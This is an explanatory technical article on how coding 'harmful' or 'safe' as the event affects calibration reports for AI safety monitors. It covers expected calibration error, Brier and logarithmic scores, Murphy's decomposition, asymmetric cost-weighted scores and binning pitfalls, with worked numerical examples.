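# How the choice of which outcome counts as the event skews calibration reports for AI safety monitors

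## What is a calibration report, and where does the choice of event enter?

A safety monitor is a model that scores the inputs or outputs of an AI system for harm. It may read a user's prompt, the system's response, or the transcript of an agent, which is an AI system that works through a task in many steps. Many monitors give the score as a probability, so a request for help with a bomb might get 0.95 and a question about bread 0.01. A calibration report compares these probabilities with the actual outcomes. If a monitor gave 0.95 to 200 requests, about 190 of them should have been harmful. The report usually includes a plot, one or two summary numbers and a description of the test set.

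The *event* is the outcome whose probability is being given, and its *complement* is the outcome that occurs whenever the event does not. A report on a monitor can use *harm coding*, which takes "harmful" as the event and records harmful cases as 1 and safe ones as 0. It can also use *safe coding*, which takes "safe" as the event and reverses those values. Since every case is either harmful or safe, a probability of 0.95 for harm carries the same information as 0.05 for safety.

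### What a monitor's score is for

Many monitors are *guard models*, language models that label a prompt or a response safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the guard reads the conversation and generates a label. If the label is "unsafe", the guard also names a category of harm, and the application rejects the query or blocks the response. An analyst can calculate a probability for each label from the raw scores that the model computes, just before it generates the label, for every word it might produce next. The analyst exponentiates the raw scores of the two label words and divides each result by the sum of the two results, which gives two probabilities that add to one.

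Other monitors are much smaller. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads the internal activations of the AI system it monitors. It costs so little to run that a company can use it on everything.

Comparing the probability with a threshold gives a yes-or-no *verdict*, and the simplest use of it is to pass or block the text. Other uses are less drastic. OpenAI's guide to its moderation service, which returns a score from 0 to 1 for each category of harm, suggests filtering content, routing a request to review, or intervening with the accounts that submit flagged material. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a cascade in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, where an earlier design might have refused them. More false alarms are therefore acceptable at the first stage. In *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark of content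 moderators, Hu (2026) considers sending the least confident decisions to a human.

Each of these uses needs its own threshold, and a probability makes the threshold easy to set. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, give the rule: act when the probability of the event exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. If letting a harmful transcript through is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold for blocking is 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09.

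The rule only works if the score can be read as a probability, and a number between 0 and 1 isn't necessarily one. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their study because those services return scores that "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". OpenAI warns customers that policies based on its category scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model.

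### When a score is a probability

A monitor is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it gives probability *p*, the event occurs in a share *p* of them. Writing *Y* = 1 when the event occurs and *S* for the monitor's score, the condition is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ the monitor gives.}$$

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. If forecasts are calibrated, it rains on about 80% of the days with an 80% chance of rain, so one dry day among them doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong. Similarly, one harmless transcript with a score of 0.70 doesn't show that a monitor is bad. Testing the score requires many transcripts that scored 0.70.

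Suppose a monitor gave 80 transcripts a 0.10 probability of harm and another 20 a probability of 0.70. Reviewers then found 4 harmful transcripts in the first group and 12 in the second. The observed frequencies are 4/80 = 0.05 and 12/20 = 0.60, so the monitor set the probability of harm too high in both groups. Giving the named event a higher probability than its observed frequency is *over-forecasting*, and giving it a lower one is *under-forecasting*.

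With the threshold of 0.09 worked out above, the application blocks all 80 transcripts scored 0.10. Suppose each harmless transcript blocked counts as one unit of loss and each harmful transcript let through counts as ten. Blocking the group wrongly stops 76 harmless transcripts, a loss of 76 units, while passing it would have let through 4 harmful ones, a loss of 40. The threshold rule was sound, but it failed here because transcripts scored 0.10 were actually harmful with a frequency of 0.05.

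This monitor still ranks the groups correctly, since it gives higher scores to the more dangerous one. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a paper on building guard models, notes that a model can rank unsafe examples well and still assign them poorly calibrated probabilities. Good ranking is enough for a deployer who only wants to review the day's worst hundred transcripts, but setting thresholds by cost also requires good calibration.

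### What the report contains

The plot in a calibration report is normally a *reliability diagram*. *Forecast verification*, a reference site by meteorologists, describes how to build one. The analyst divides the range of forecast probabilities into bins, then plots the observed frequency of the event in each bin against the forecast probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate over-forecasting, and points above it indicate under-forecasting. The invented monitor's two points, (0.10, 0.05) and (0.70, 0.60), are both below it. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts, published by Hallenbeck in 1920, that includes a point above the diagonal. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, a frequency of 53%.

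Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number: the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of cases in it. When the analyst computes it on the probability of one named event, it is the *event ECE*:

$$\text{event ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of cases, *B* the number of bins and *n_b* the number of cases in bin *b*. The bar over *p* marks the average forecast in the bin, and the bar over *y* the share of its cases in which the event occurred. For the invented log the sum is 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.06. (Liu and colleagues put a different probability into the same formula, that of whichever verdict the guard gave, and so obtain a different quantity, the confidence ECE.)

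The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each forecast and its outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Among the 80 transcripts scored 0.10, each of the 4 harmful ones adds (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 to the sum and each of the 76 harmless ones adds 0.10² = 0.01, for a total of 4. Among the 20 scored 0.70, each of the 12 harmful ones adds 0.09 and each of the 8 harmless ones adds 0.49, for a total of 5. Dividing the combined sum of 9 by the 100 transcripts gives a Brier score of 0.09. For both measures, lower is better and zero is perfect.

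The last part of a calibration report is the *base rate*, the share of harmful cases in the set. In the log it is 16/100, or 0.16. In a set of 10,000 transcripts with 480 harmful ones, it would be 0.048.

A report should not rest on ECE alone. A monitor that gave every transcript in the log a score of 0.16, the base rate, would be perfectly calibrated on that log, with an event ECE of zero, but it would be useless because it could not distinguish between transcripts. Its Brier score would be 0.16 × 0.84, about 0.13, which is worse than the 0.09 of the miscalibrated monitor that separates the two groups.

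### Where someone chooses the event

All of these quantities presuppose an event, and several people may have a hand in choosing it before the report exists.

Whoever writes the monitor's instructions makes the first choice of event by deciding what to ask. A judge is a language model prompted to evaluate text. The judge in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) is prompted to report whether an output "looks safe or not" as a number in a field named "safetyScore", where a high number means the output looks safe. Guard models also differ in the labels they use. Liu and colleagues list "safe / unsafe", "harmful / unharmful" and "yes / no" as label pairs in use. If the labels are "yes / no", a reader can't tell what a probability of 0.9 for "yes" refers to without reading the instruction.

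The analyst must also choose how to code the test data. Hu combined seven safety benchmarks that recorded their labels in different ways. BeaverTails, a collection of prompts paired with responses, has a field named `is_safe`; another benchmark separates moral from immoral actions; a third uses human toxicity ratings from 1 to 5. Hu mapped them all to one decision, flag or do not flag, with flagging as the positive class, which meant reversing the BeaverTails field. An analyst who forgot to reverse it would be comparing probabilities of harm with a record of safety. Cases scored 0.05 would be labelled 1 about 95% of the time, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that a well-calibrated monitor was poorly calibrated. This would be a mistake because the forecasts and outcomes would refer to different events, whereas a change of coding reverses both together.

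Researchers must then choose which number to plot on the horizontal axis. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guard models adapted to a local language context, describes a step that other papers often leave to the code. The guard's first word is "safe" or "unsafe", and the software returns the probability of that word. The researchers keep this probability if the word is "unsafe" and subtract it from one if the word is "safe", so an answer of "safe" with probability 0.97 becomes a 0.03 probability of harm. Without the subtraction, the axis would show the probability of harm for some cases and of safety for others.

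Hu's records show that a single decision offers three candidates for the event. If a moderator puts 0.20 on "flag" and 0.80 on "do not flag", its probability of harm is 0.20, its probability of safety is 0.80, and its confidence in its own verdict is 0.80. If it puts 0.90 on "flag", the three numbers are 0.90, 0.10 and 0.90. The confidence equals the probability of safety in the first case and the probability of harm in the second.

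The names of the errors also depend on the event. Forecasters sort yes/no forecasts into hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives. A miss is an event that occurred after a "no" forecast. Machine-learning papers call the event the *positive class*, a miss a false negative and a false alarm a false positive. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), the positive class is risk, so a false positive is a needless warning and a false negative is a danger the guardrail missed. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) likewise labels malicious inputs 1 and calls the false-negative rate the missed-attack rate, which is harder to misread.

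### Two conventions

People who build detectors usually use harm coding. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) train a guard to forecast, from the first few steps of a response, whether the finished response will be unsafe. They sample 16 continuations from the same starting point, have a judge model rate each one, with 1 meaning unsafe, and use the average rating as the target. They compute the Brier score and ten-bin ECE by comparing the predicted risk of an unsafe response with this target, so their ECE is an event ECE with harm as the event.

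People who verify machines often treat safety as the event, because they want to establish that a system stays within its safe states. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, predict from camera images whether a small racing car will still be on the track some frames later. They label safe situations 1 and unsafe ones 0, and they compute both ECE and the Brier score on the predicted probability of safety. A false positive is therefore an unsafe situation predicted to be safe. A low false-positive rate in the racing-car results means that the predictor missed few dangers, but a reader who comes from *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* could think it means few needless warnings.

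Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, discuss the two conventions in a footnote. Their method is a layer that corrects the verdicts of existing safety classifiers. They assign 1 to unsafe, following the detection literature, and add that verification work often assigns 1 to the safe state, "but the choice is notational". This is right for their own method, because the layer estimates the probability that a classifier's verdict conflicts with the deployer's written policy, and that doesn't depend on which class is labeled 1.

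Producing a calibration report involves sorting cases into bins, averaging the gaps, perhaps dividing by the number of cases in one class, and describing the result in words such as "over-forecasting" that make sense only relative to an event. The footnote does not establish when the choice of event is only notation and when it changes what a reader concludes about the monitor.

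## Does swapping harmful for safe change calibration in principle?

Swapping harmful for safe does not change calibration, provided the analyst swaps the forecasts and the outcomes together. A monitor that is calibrated for harm is also calibrated for safety, and a miscalibrated monitor is off by the same amount under both codings. Sandoval and Topcu were therefore right, as far as calibration goes, to call the choice notational. The swap does reverse the direction of every error, and it changes any score that weights the two kinds of mistake differently, unless the analyst swaps the weights as well.

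### The proof

Let *p* be the probability of harm that a monitor gives a case, and let *y* be 1 if the case is harmful and 0 if it is safe. Safe coding replaces them with

$$q = 1 - p, \qquad z = 1 - y.$$

The cases with a harm forecast of *p* = 0.05 are the same cases that have a safety forecast of *q* = 0.95, so both codings sort the cases into the same groups. If the monitor is calibrated for harm, 5% of the cases in this group are harmful. The other 95% are safe, so the 0.95 forecast for safety is calibrated too.

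Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, write out the general argument. With *S* for the monitor's probability of harm, and capital letters for the outcomes,

$$P(Z = 1 \mid 1 - S = q) = P(Y = 0 \mid S = 1 - q) = 1 - P(Y = 1 \mid S = 1 - q) = 1 - (1 - q) = q.$$

The first equality only renames the group and the outcome. The second holds because every case is either harmful or safe, and the third holds because the monitor is calibrated for harm.

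Cao and colleagues studied how people rely on an image classifier that tells melanoma from harmless moles. They checked its calibration only for the cancer class, on 50 held-out images, but participants saw suggestions of both "cancer" and "benign", some of which came with a statement of how often such a suggestion is right. The proof let them derive the statements for both classes from that one check.

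Strictly, the proof covers only perfect calibration, and the classifier's ECE was 0.06 even after the researchers had adjusted its outputs. A slightly different calculation deals with imperfect monitors. Take a group of cases that all received the forecast *p*, and write a bar over *y* for the share of them in which the event occurred. After the swap, the gap between frequency and forecast is

$$\bar{z} - q = (1 - \bar{y}) - (1 - p) = -(\bar{y} - p).$$

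Swapping the event changes the sign of each bin's gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, but not its size. Event ECE averages the sizes of these gaps, so if it is 0.06 for cancer, it is also 0.06 for benign moles, as long as the same images share a bin.

The proof above assumes that *q* is calculated as 1 − *p*. If someone asks a language model separately how likely a transcript is to be safe, its answer may not equal 1 − *p*, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

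### An example under both codings

A hypothetical monitor scored 10,000 transcripts using only three values, and reviewers then labelled every transcript. Each gap in the table is the observed frequency minus the forecast.

| Transcripts | Harmful | Forecast of harm | Frequency of harm | Gap | Forecast of safety | Frequency of safety | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 180 | 0.01 | 0.02 | +0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
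| 800 | 160 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 200 | 140 | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 |

On a reliability diagram, the swap moves the point (0.90, 0.70) to (0.10, 0.30) and moves the other two points in the same way. This rotates the whole diagram by 180 degrees about its centre, (0.5, 0.5). The diagonal maps onto itself, and a point that was 0.20 below it is now 0.20 above it.

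The turn is easy to confuse with a reflection, which results from the coding mistake described earlier. Reversing the outcomes but not the forecasts flips the diagram top to bottom and moves the point (0.01, 0.02) to (0.01, 0.98), far from the diagonal.

### The direction of the error

Suppose a report calls the monitor in the table "overconfident", meaning that it gives the event too high a probability. For the 200 transcripts in the last row, that description is correct under harm coding and wrong under safe coding. The monitor's probabilities implied 180 harmful transcripts and 20 safe ones, but 140 were harmful and 60 were safe. The forecast was too high for harm and too low for safety by the same 40 transcripts, so the two codings describe the same error.

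The overall bias also changes sign. The forecasts add up to an expected 510 harmful transcripts, but reviewers found 480, so the monitor over-forecasts harm by 0.003 on average. Under safe coding, the forecasts add up to an expected 9,490 safe transcripts, but there were 9,520, so the monitor under-forecasts safety by the same amount. Despite this average, the monitor under-forecasts harm for nine transcripts in ten.

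"Overconfident" also commonly means that forecasts are too extreme, that is, too close to 0 or 1. Swapping the event doesn't change whether a forecast is overconfident in this sense. A forecast of 0.90 with a frequency of 0.70 becomes a forecast of 0.10 with a frequency of 0.30, and both are too extreme. The 0.01 forecasts are also too extreme, while the 0.30 forecasts are not extreme enough. So a monitor can over-forecast harm in one group, under-forecast it in another, and be too extreme in both. A phrase such as "over-forecasts harm above 0.2" avoids the ambiguity because it names the event.

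### Scores that keep their value

The Brier score is complement-symmetric, meaning that it keeps its value when event and complement trade places in both forecasts and outcomes. For each case,

$$(q - z)^2 = \bigl((1 - p) - (1 - y)\bigr)^2 = (y - p)^2 = (p - y)^2.$$

The *logarithmic score* is the other widely used score for probabilities. It charges a forecaster the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A transcript that scored 0.01 for harm and turned out to be harmful adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, whereas a harmless one with the same score adds only 0.01. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, write this score in a form that makes its symmetry visible:

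$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\,\lvert y_i + p_i - 1 \rvert.$$

Swapping the coding turns *y* + *p* − 1 into its negative, and the absolute value removes the difference.

Both scores are symmetric because they depend only on the probability given to the actual outcome. If a monitor gave a harmful transcript a 0.90 probability of harm, that probability is 0.90 whether "harmful" or "safe" counts as the event. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020) defines a score so that a forecaster who gives rain a probability *p* earns *f*(*p*) if it rains and *f*(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Any score of this form is complement-symmetric because the same function *f* applies in both cases.

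A symmetric score can still be a bad one. A score is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier and logarithmic scores are proper. Jolliffe and Stephenson compare them with a linear score, the average of |*p* − *y*|, which is as symmetric but not proper. Someone who believes that the probability of harm is 0.3 and reports *p* has an expected linear score of 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), or 0.3 + 0.4*p*. Lower scores are better, so the best report is 0. A developer who tuned a monitor on this score would push its forecasts toward 0 and 1, and the monitor would score equally well under both codings.

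### Murphy's decomposition

A Brier score of 0.036 could belong to a monitor with poor calibration or to one that separates the cases badly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to tell these apart, by splitting the score into three parts. Write *n_k* for the number of cases in group *k*, where every case has the forecast *p_k*. The event occurs in a share *ȳ_k* of that group and a share *ȳ* of the whole set. Then

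$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - \bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{y}(1 - \bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The derivation takes two steps. Within a group, the mean squared error is the squared gap plus the variance of the outcomes. For the 800 transcripts scored 0.30, this is 0.10² + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.17. Averaging the squared gaps over all groups gives the reliability term. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) then uses the law of total variance to rewrite the average variance within the groups as the variance of all the outcomes (the uncertainty) minus the variance between the groups (the resolution).

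Despite its name, reliability measures error, so a calibrated monitor has a reliability of zero. It squares each calibration gap, so large gaps count for more than they do in event ECE. In the example, the 200 transcripts scored 0.90 account for 0.0040 of the event ECE of 0.0210 (about a fifth), but 0.00080 of the reliability of 0.00169 (nearly half).

Resolution is high when the groups differ in how often the event occurs. Higher resolution is better because it lowers the Brier score. The monitor described earlier, which gives every transcript the base rate, has only one group, so its resolution is zero.

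Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. It is a natural benchmark because it equals the Brier score of a monitor that always forecasts the base rate. Siegert (2013) points out in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* that forecasts beat this benchmark only if their resolution exceeds their reliability term. He constructs a forecaster that fails this test. The event has one of six equally common probabilities, from 0.05 to 0.55 in steps of 0.10. The forecasts are exactly right in five of these groups, but when the true probability is 0.55 the forecaster says 1. Reliability is 0.034 and resolution is 0.029, so forecasting 0.30 every time would score better. Under the opposite coding, the forecast in the bad group is 0 for something that happens 45% of the time, and the forecaster loses to the benchmark by the same margin.

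The swap does not change any of the three terms. In the reliability term, *p_k* − *ȳ_k* changes sign, but squaring removes the sign. The same happens to *ȳ_k* − *ȳ* in the resolution term. In the uncertainty term, the two factors switch places, so their product stays the same.

The resolution term ignores direction, which helps with diagnosing coding mistakes. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) explains this with a classifier that always forecasts the opposite of the truth. Its resolution is as high as possible, and its reliability term is 1, the worst possible value. Something similar happens if an analyst reverses the outcomes in the 10,000-transcript example but not the forecasts. Resolution and uncertainty stay the same, but the reliability term rises from 0.002 to 0.874 and the Brier score from 0.036 to 0.909. If a monitor seems to separate the cases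 well but has a very large reliability term, its labels are probably reversed.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends Murphy's result from squared error to other proper scores, including the logarithmic score. For the logarithmic score, the uncertainty term is the entropy of the base rate, another measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. In the example, the logarithmic score of 0.1491 splits into a reliability of 0.0087, a resolution of 0.0521 and an uncertainty of 0.1926. These values also stay the same when harmful and safe are swapped.

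### When a bin mixes forecasts

The decomposition above is exact because every case in a group has the same forecast. Most real monitors give thousands of different values, so analysts put neighbouring values into one bin and treat the bin as a group. The three terms then describe a monitor that replaces each forecast with the average of its bin, and they generally don't add up to the original monitor's Brier score.

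Suppose the analyst puts the 0.30 and 0.90 groups of the example into one bin. It holds 1,000 transcripts, with an average forecast of 0.42 and a frequency of harm of 0.30. The three terms now add up to 0.04017, whereas the true Brier score is 0.03633. Prati and Johari give an exact expression for the difference:

$$\text{Brier} - \text{binned Brier} = V - 2C.$$

Here *V* is the variance of the forecasts inside the bins and *C* is the covariance between forecast and outcome inside the bins, both averaged over all cases. *C* is positive if the higher forecasts in a bin go with more frequent harm. In the example *V* is 0.00576 and *C* is 0.00480, so *V* − 2*C* is −0.00384. The crude monitor scores worse because it no longer distinguishes between 0.30 and 0.90.

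Neither correction depends on which outcome counts as the event. Swapping the outcomes reverses the sign of each forecast's deviation from its bin average and each outcome's deviation from its bin frequency. The variance squares the deviations and the covariance multiplies the two kinds together, so the sign changes cancel.

For mixed bins, the symmetry holds only if cases that shared a bin before the swap still share one afterwards. For example, a bin from 0.2 to 1 for harm has to become a bin from 0 to 0.8 for safety. Software may break this condition without warning, such as when a forecast lies exactly on the edge of a bin.

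### The full comparison

With each of the three forecast values as its own group, the example gives the following figures.

| Quantity | Harm coding | Safe coding |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of the event | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| Average forecast | 0.051 | 0.949 |
| Average forecast minus base rate | +0.003 | −0.003 |
| Event ECE | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Reliability | 0.00169 | 0.00169 |
| Resolution | 0.01106 | 0.01106 |
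| Uncertainty | 0.04570 | 0.04570 |
| Brier score | 0.03633 | 0.03633 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.1491 | 0.1491 |
| Skill against the base rate | 0.205 | 0.205 |

The last row is a *skill score*, which measures how much better a set of forecasts is than some reference. Jolliffe and Stephenson define it as one minus the ratio of the forecasts' Brier score to the reference's. The reference here is a forecaster who always gives the base rate, so the skill is 1 − 0.03633/0.04570, or 0.205, which means the monitor's Brier score is about a fifth lower than the reference's.

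The skill score is symmetric only because the reference forecast changes with the coding, from 0.048 for harm to 0.952 for safety. A reference that always gives the event a probability of zero breaks the symmetry. Under harm coding, this means forecasting that everything is safe, which has a Brier score of 0.048, and the monitor's skill against it is 0.24. Under safe coding, it means forecasting that everything is harmful, which has a much worse Brier score of 0.952 and so raises the monitor's skill to 0.96 without any improvement in the monitor.

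Two reports can also give different Brier scores because they scale the score differently, regardless of which class they treat as the event. Glenn Brier's original 1950 score adds up the squared errors over all classes. With two classes the sum is (*p* − *y*)² + (*q* − *z*)². The two terms are equal, so the sum is twice the single-event score, or 0.0727 in the example. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) divides the sum by the number of classes, which returns it to 0.0363. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) keeps the single term and calls it the half-Brier score. *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) uses the same name for half of the single term, which would be 0.0182. If one Brier score is exactly two or four times another, readers should check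 the definitions before comparing the monitors.

### Scores with unequal costs

The symmetric scores treat an unexpected harmful outcome the same as an unexpected safe one, though many deployers would not. Elliott and colleagues discuss a government that must decide whether to admit plants or animals that might become invasive. Mistaking an invasive species for a safe one may be devastating for consumers, while turning away a safe one does them much less harm. For importers, turning away a safe species is the worse mistake. Elliott and colleagues note that a symmetric score weighs the two parties equally, which may be wrong when public safety is at stake.

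The simplest score with unequal penalties turns each forecast into a yes-or-no decision and penalizes wrong decisions. *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* (Merkle and Steyvers, 2013) describes a version in which the penalty is *c* for a false alarm and 1 − *c* for a miss. The threshold rule given earlier then sets the threshold at *c*. With *c* = 0.2, the penalty for a miss is four times that for a false alarm, and the deployer blocks any transcript whose probability of harm is above 0.2.

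In the example, the deployer blocks the 0.30 and 0.90 groups. This stops 700 harmless transcripts and lets 180 harmful ones through, for an average loss of 0.0284 per transcript. If the analyst then makes "safe" the event but leaves the setting at 0.2, the deployer passes every transcript whose probability of safety is above 0.2 and blocks only the 0.90 group.

| Coding and threshold | Harmful transcripts passed | Safe transcripts blocked | Cost per transcript |
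|---|---|---|---|
| Harm coding, 0.2 | 180, at 0.8 each | 700, at 0.2 each | 0.0284 |
| Safe coding, 0.2 | 340, at 0.2 each | 60, at 0.8 each | 0.0116 |
| Safe coding, 0.8 | 180, at 0.8 each | 700, at 0.2 each | 0.0284 |

The cost appears to fall by more than half, even though almost twice as many harmful transcripts get through, because the names of the two errors have been swapped. Under safe coding, a "false alarm" is a harmful transcript that the monitor called safe, and *c* = 0.2 gives this error the smaller weight.

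The fall in loss comes entirely from the new error weights, not from the different verdicts on the middle group. Under the original weights, passing 340 harmful transcripts and blocking 60 safe ones also gives a loss of 0.0284, because the middle group is harmful exactly 20% of the time, and at that rate passing and blocking give the same loss. Moving the threshold to 0.8 restores both the original verdicts and the original weights. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) proves a general theorem of this kind: the reduction in loss that the evidence makes possible stays the same when the classes are swapped, provided that *c* becomes 1 − *c*.

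According to the same work, every proper score is, under mild technical conditions, a weighted average of these costs over all thresholds *c* between 0 and 1. Scores differ in the weight *w*(*c*) they give each threshold. The swap sends *c* to 1 − *c*, so a proper score is complement-symmetric exactly when *w*(*c*) = *w*(1 − *c*). The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. The logarithmic score uses 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which puts heavy but equal weight on thresholds near 0 and near 1.

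Elliott and colleagues also list two proper scores with lopsided weights. The one they call As1 uses the weight 1/*c*, which favours low thresholds and so suits people who are afraid of misses. As2 uses 1/(1 − *c*) and suits people who are afraid of false alarms. Written as a loss, As1 charges −ln *p* + *p* − 1 if the event occurs and *p* if it doesn't. The example's average As1 loss is 0.1066 with harm as the event. It drops to 0.0425 if the analyst changes to safe coding and keeps As1, and returns to 0.1066 if the analyst changes to As2 as well. (The two losses add up to the logarithmic score of 0.1491, because the two weights add up to the logarithmic score's weight.)

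A wrongly mirrored score could also change which monitor looks best. Merkle and Steyvers scored ten people's forecasts on the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events, with 1 standing for a change from the status quo. They used a family of scores whose weight is *c*^(α−1)(1 − *c*)^(β−1). Setting α = β = 1 gives the same rankings as the Brier score. With α = 9 and β = 3, the score penalises high forecasts of change most heavily when nothing changes, and the person ranked sixth by the Brier score came first. Someone who recoded "no change" as the event would have to swap α and β to keep this ranking. With only ten forecasters, the specific change in ranking means little, but it shows that lopsided weights can matter a good deal in practice.

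A score can be asymmetric for reasons other than costs. Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, observed that under the usual scores a calibrated forecaster gets the worst expected score at a probability of one half. He proposed a family of scores that can put this low point elsewhere, and applied one to rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service. *Asymmetric, Closed-Form, Finite-Parameter Models of Multinomial Choice* (2016) explains that he wanted the low point at the probability that corresponds to "knowing nothing". For a monitor, a natural choice is the base rate, which is 0.048 for harm. Under safe coding, the low point must move to 0.952. An analyst who left it at 0.048 would be measuring the monitor's skill against a forecaster who expects 95% of transcripts to be harmful.

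If the analyst ties the setting to the base rate of whichever event the report names, swapping the event automatically changes the setting to one minus its old value. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) contains a proper score that works this way, with the base rate as both the threshold and the penalty for a false alarm. In the example, the threshold is 0.048 under harm coding and 0.952 under safe coding, and the resulting penalty is 0.0205 per transcript under both.

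Deployers may not know the base rate exactly. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for medical models, where the share of patients who are sick often differs between testing and use. It averages cost-weighted performance over a range of plausible shares. A deployer who expects 1% to 10% of transcripts to be harmful could do the same, but if safe is coded as the event, the range must be 90% to 99%.

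## Why can the computed error change when the labels are swapped?

Swapping the labels is certain to leave event ECE unchanged only if the same cases share a bin under both codings. Common binning rules don't guarantee this, because they can treat *p* differently from 1 − *p*, so the computed error can change even though the monitor and the data are the same. It can change far more if the software pairs the probability of one outcome with the record of the other.

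### Scores on the edge of a bin

Suppose an analyst uses ten bins, (0, 0.1], (0.1, 0.2] and so on up to (0.9, 1], each including its upper edge. A monitor gives 500 cases a 0.05 probability of harm and another 500 a 0.10 probability. It has ranked the two groups wrongly, because 10% of the cases scored 0.05 are harmful and only 5% of those scored 0.10 are.

| Coding | Bin | Cases | Average forecast | Observed frequency | Gap |
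|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | (0, 0.1] | 1,000 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Safe | (0.8, 0.9] | 500 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| Safe | (0.9, 1] | 500 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

Event ECE is 0 under harm coding and 0.05 under safe coding. The 0.05 is correct, since both groups' forecasts miss by that much. Harm coding gives 0 because it puts both groups in one bin, where their errors cancel. Hanada and Futami (2026) write in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that binning "can conceal opposite residuals within a bin".

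Safe coding has no general advantage. If each bin included its lower edge instead, harm coding would separate the two groups and safe coding would pool them. With five bins instead of ten, both codings would pool the groups and give an error of zero, so agreement between the codings doesn't prove the computed error is right.

Only cases that lie exactly on a bin edge can change bins. Moving a group of them takes its total error out of one bin and adds it to another, and neither bin's contribution to event ECE can change by more than that total. Each edge can therefore change event ECE by at most twice the share of cases on it times the size of their average gap, and the swap can change it by at most the sum of these limits over all edges. In the example, the limit is 2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.05, which equals the actual change.

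A probability calculated from a guard model's raw label scores, such as 0.0973, will almost never fall exactly on a bin edge. But a judge that has to write down a probability will tend to choose a round number like 0.1 or 0.9, and analysts usually put their bin edges at the same numbers. A monitor that averages ten yes-or-no answers is an extreme case, because all its scores are multiples of 0.1. If the lowest bin also includes 0, harm coding pools the scores 0 and 0.1 but separates 0.9 from 1, and safe coding does the reverse. Since most traffic is harmless, most cases will probably score 0 or 0.1, where harm coding can hide errors by pooling the two scores.

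Scores of exactly 0 are also a problem because the interval (0, 0.1] excludes them. A program that follows the notation literally drops every case to which the monitor gave a zero probability of harm. Under safe coding, those cases have a forecast of 1, so the program keeps them. If some of them were harmful, harm coding would leave out the monitor's most confident misses.

### Bins with equal numbers of cases

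Equal-width bins work badly when the event is rare. Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, point out that a few bins then hold most of the forecasts, while the others hold too few for a reliable frequency. One response is to choose the edges so that every bin holds the same number of cases, but this creates new difficulties when forecasts are tied or the cases don't divide evenly among the bins.

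Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, has both kinds of bin. Its documentation for *calibration_curve* describes the "quantile" bins as having "the same number of samples". But the code in *sklearn/calibration.py* uses percentiles of the forecasts as edges and keeps identical forecasts together, so the bins can be very unequal.

In the 10,000-transcript example, 9,000 transcripts have a score of 0.01. With five quantile bins under harm coding, all four inner edges are therefore at 0.01, so those 9,000 transcripts go into the lowest bin and the other 1,000 into the highest. Event ECE with these bins is still 0.021, because the monitor over-forecasts harm for both groups that share a bin.

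When "safe" is coded as the event, all four inner bin edges are at 0.99. Each bin includes its upper edge, so all 10,000 transcripts fall in the lowest bin. The diagram therefore has only one point, at (0.949, 0.952), almost on the diagonal, and event ECE drops to 0.003, a seventh of its correct value.

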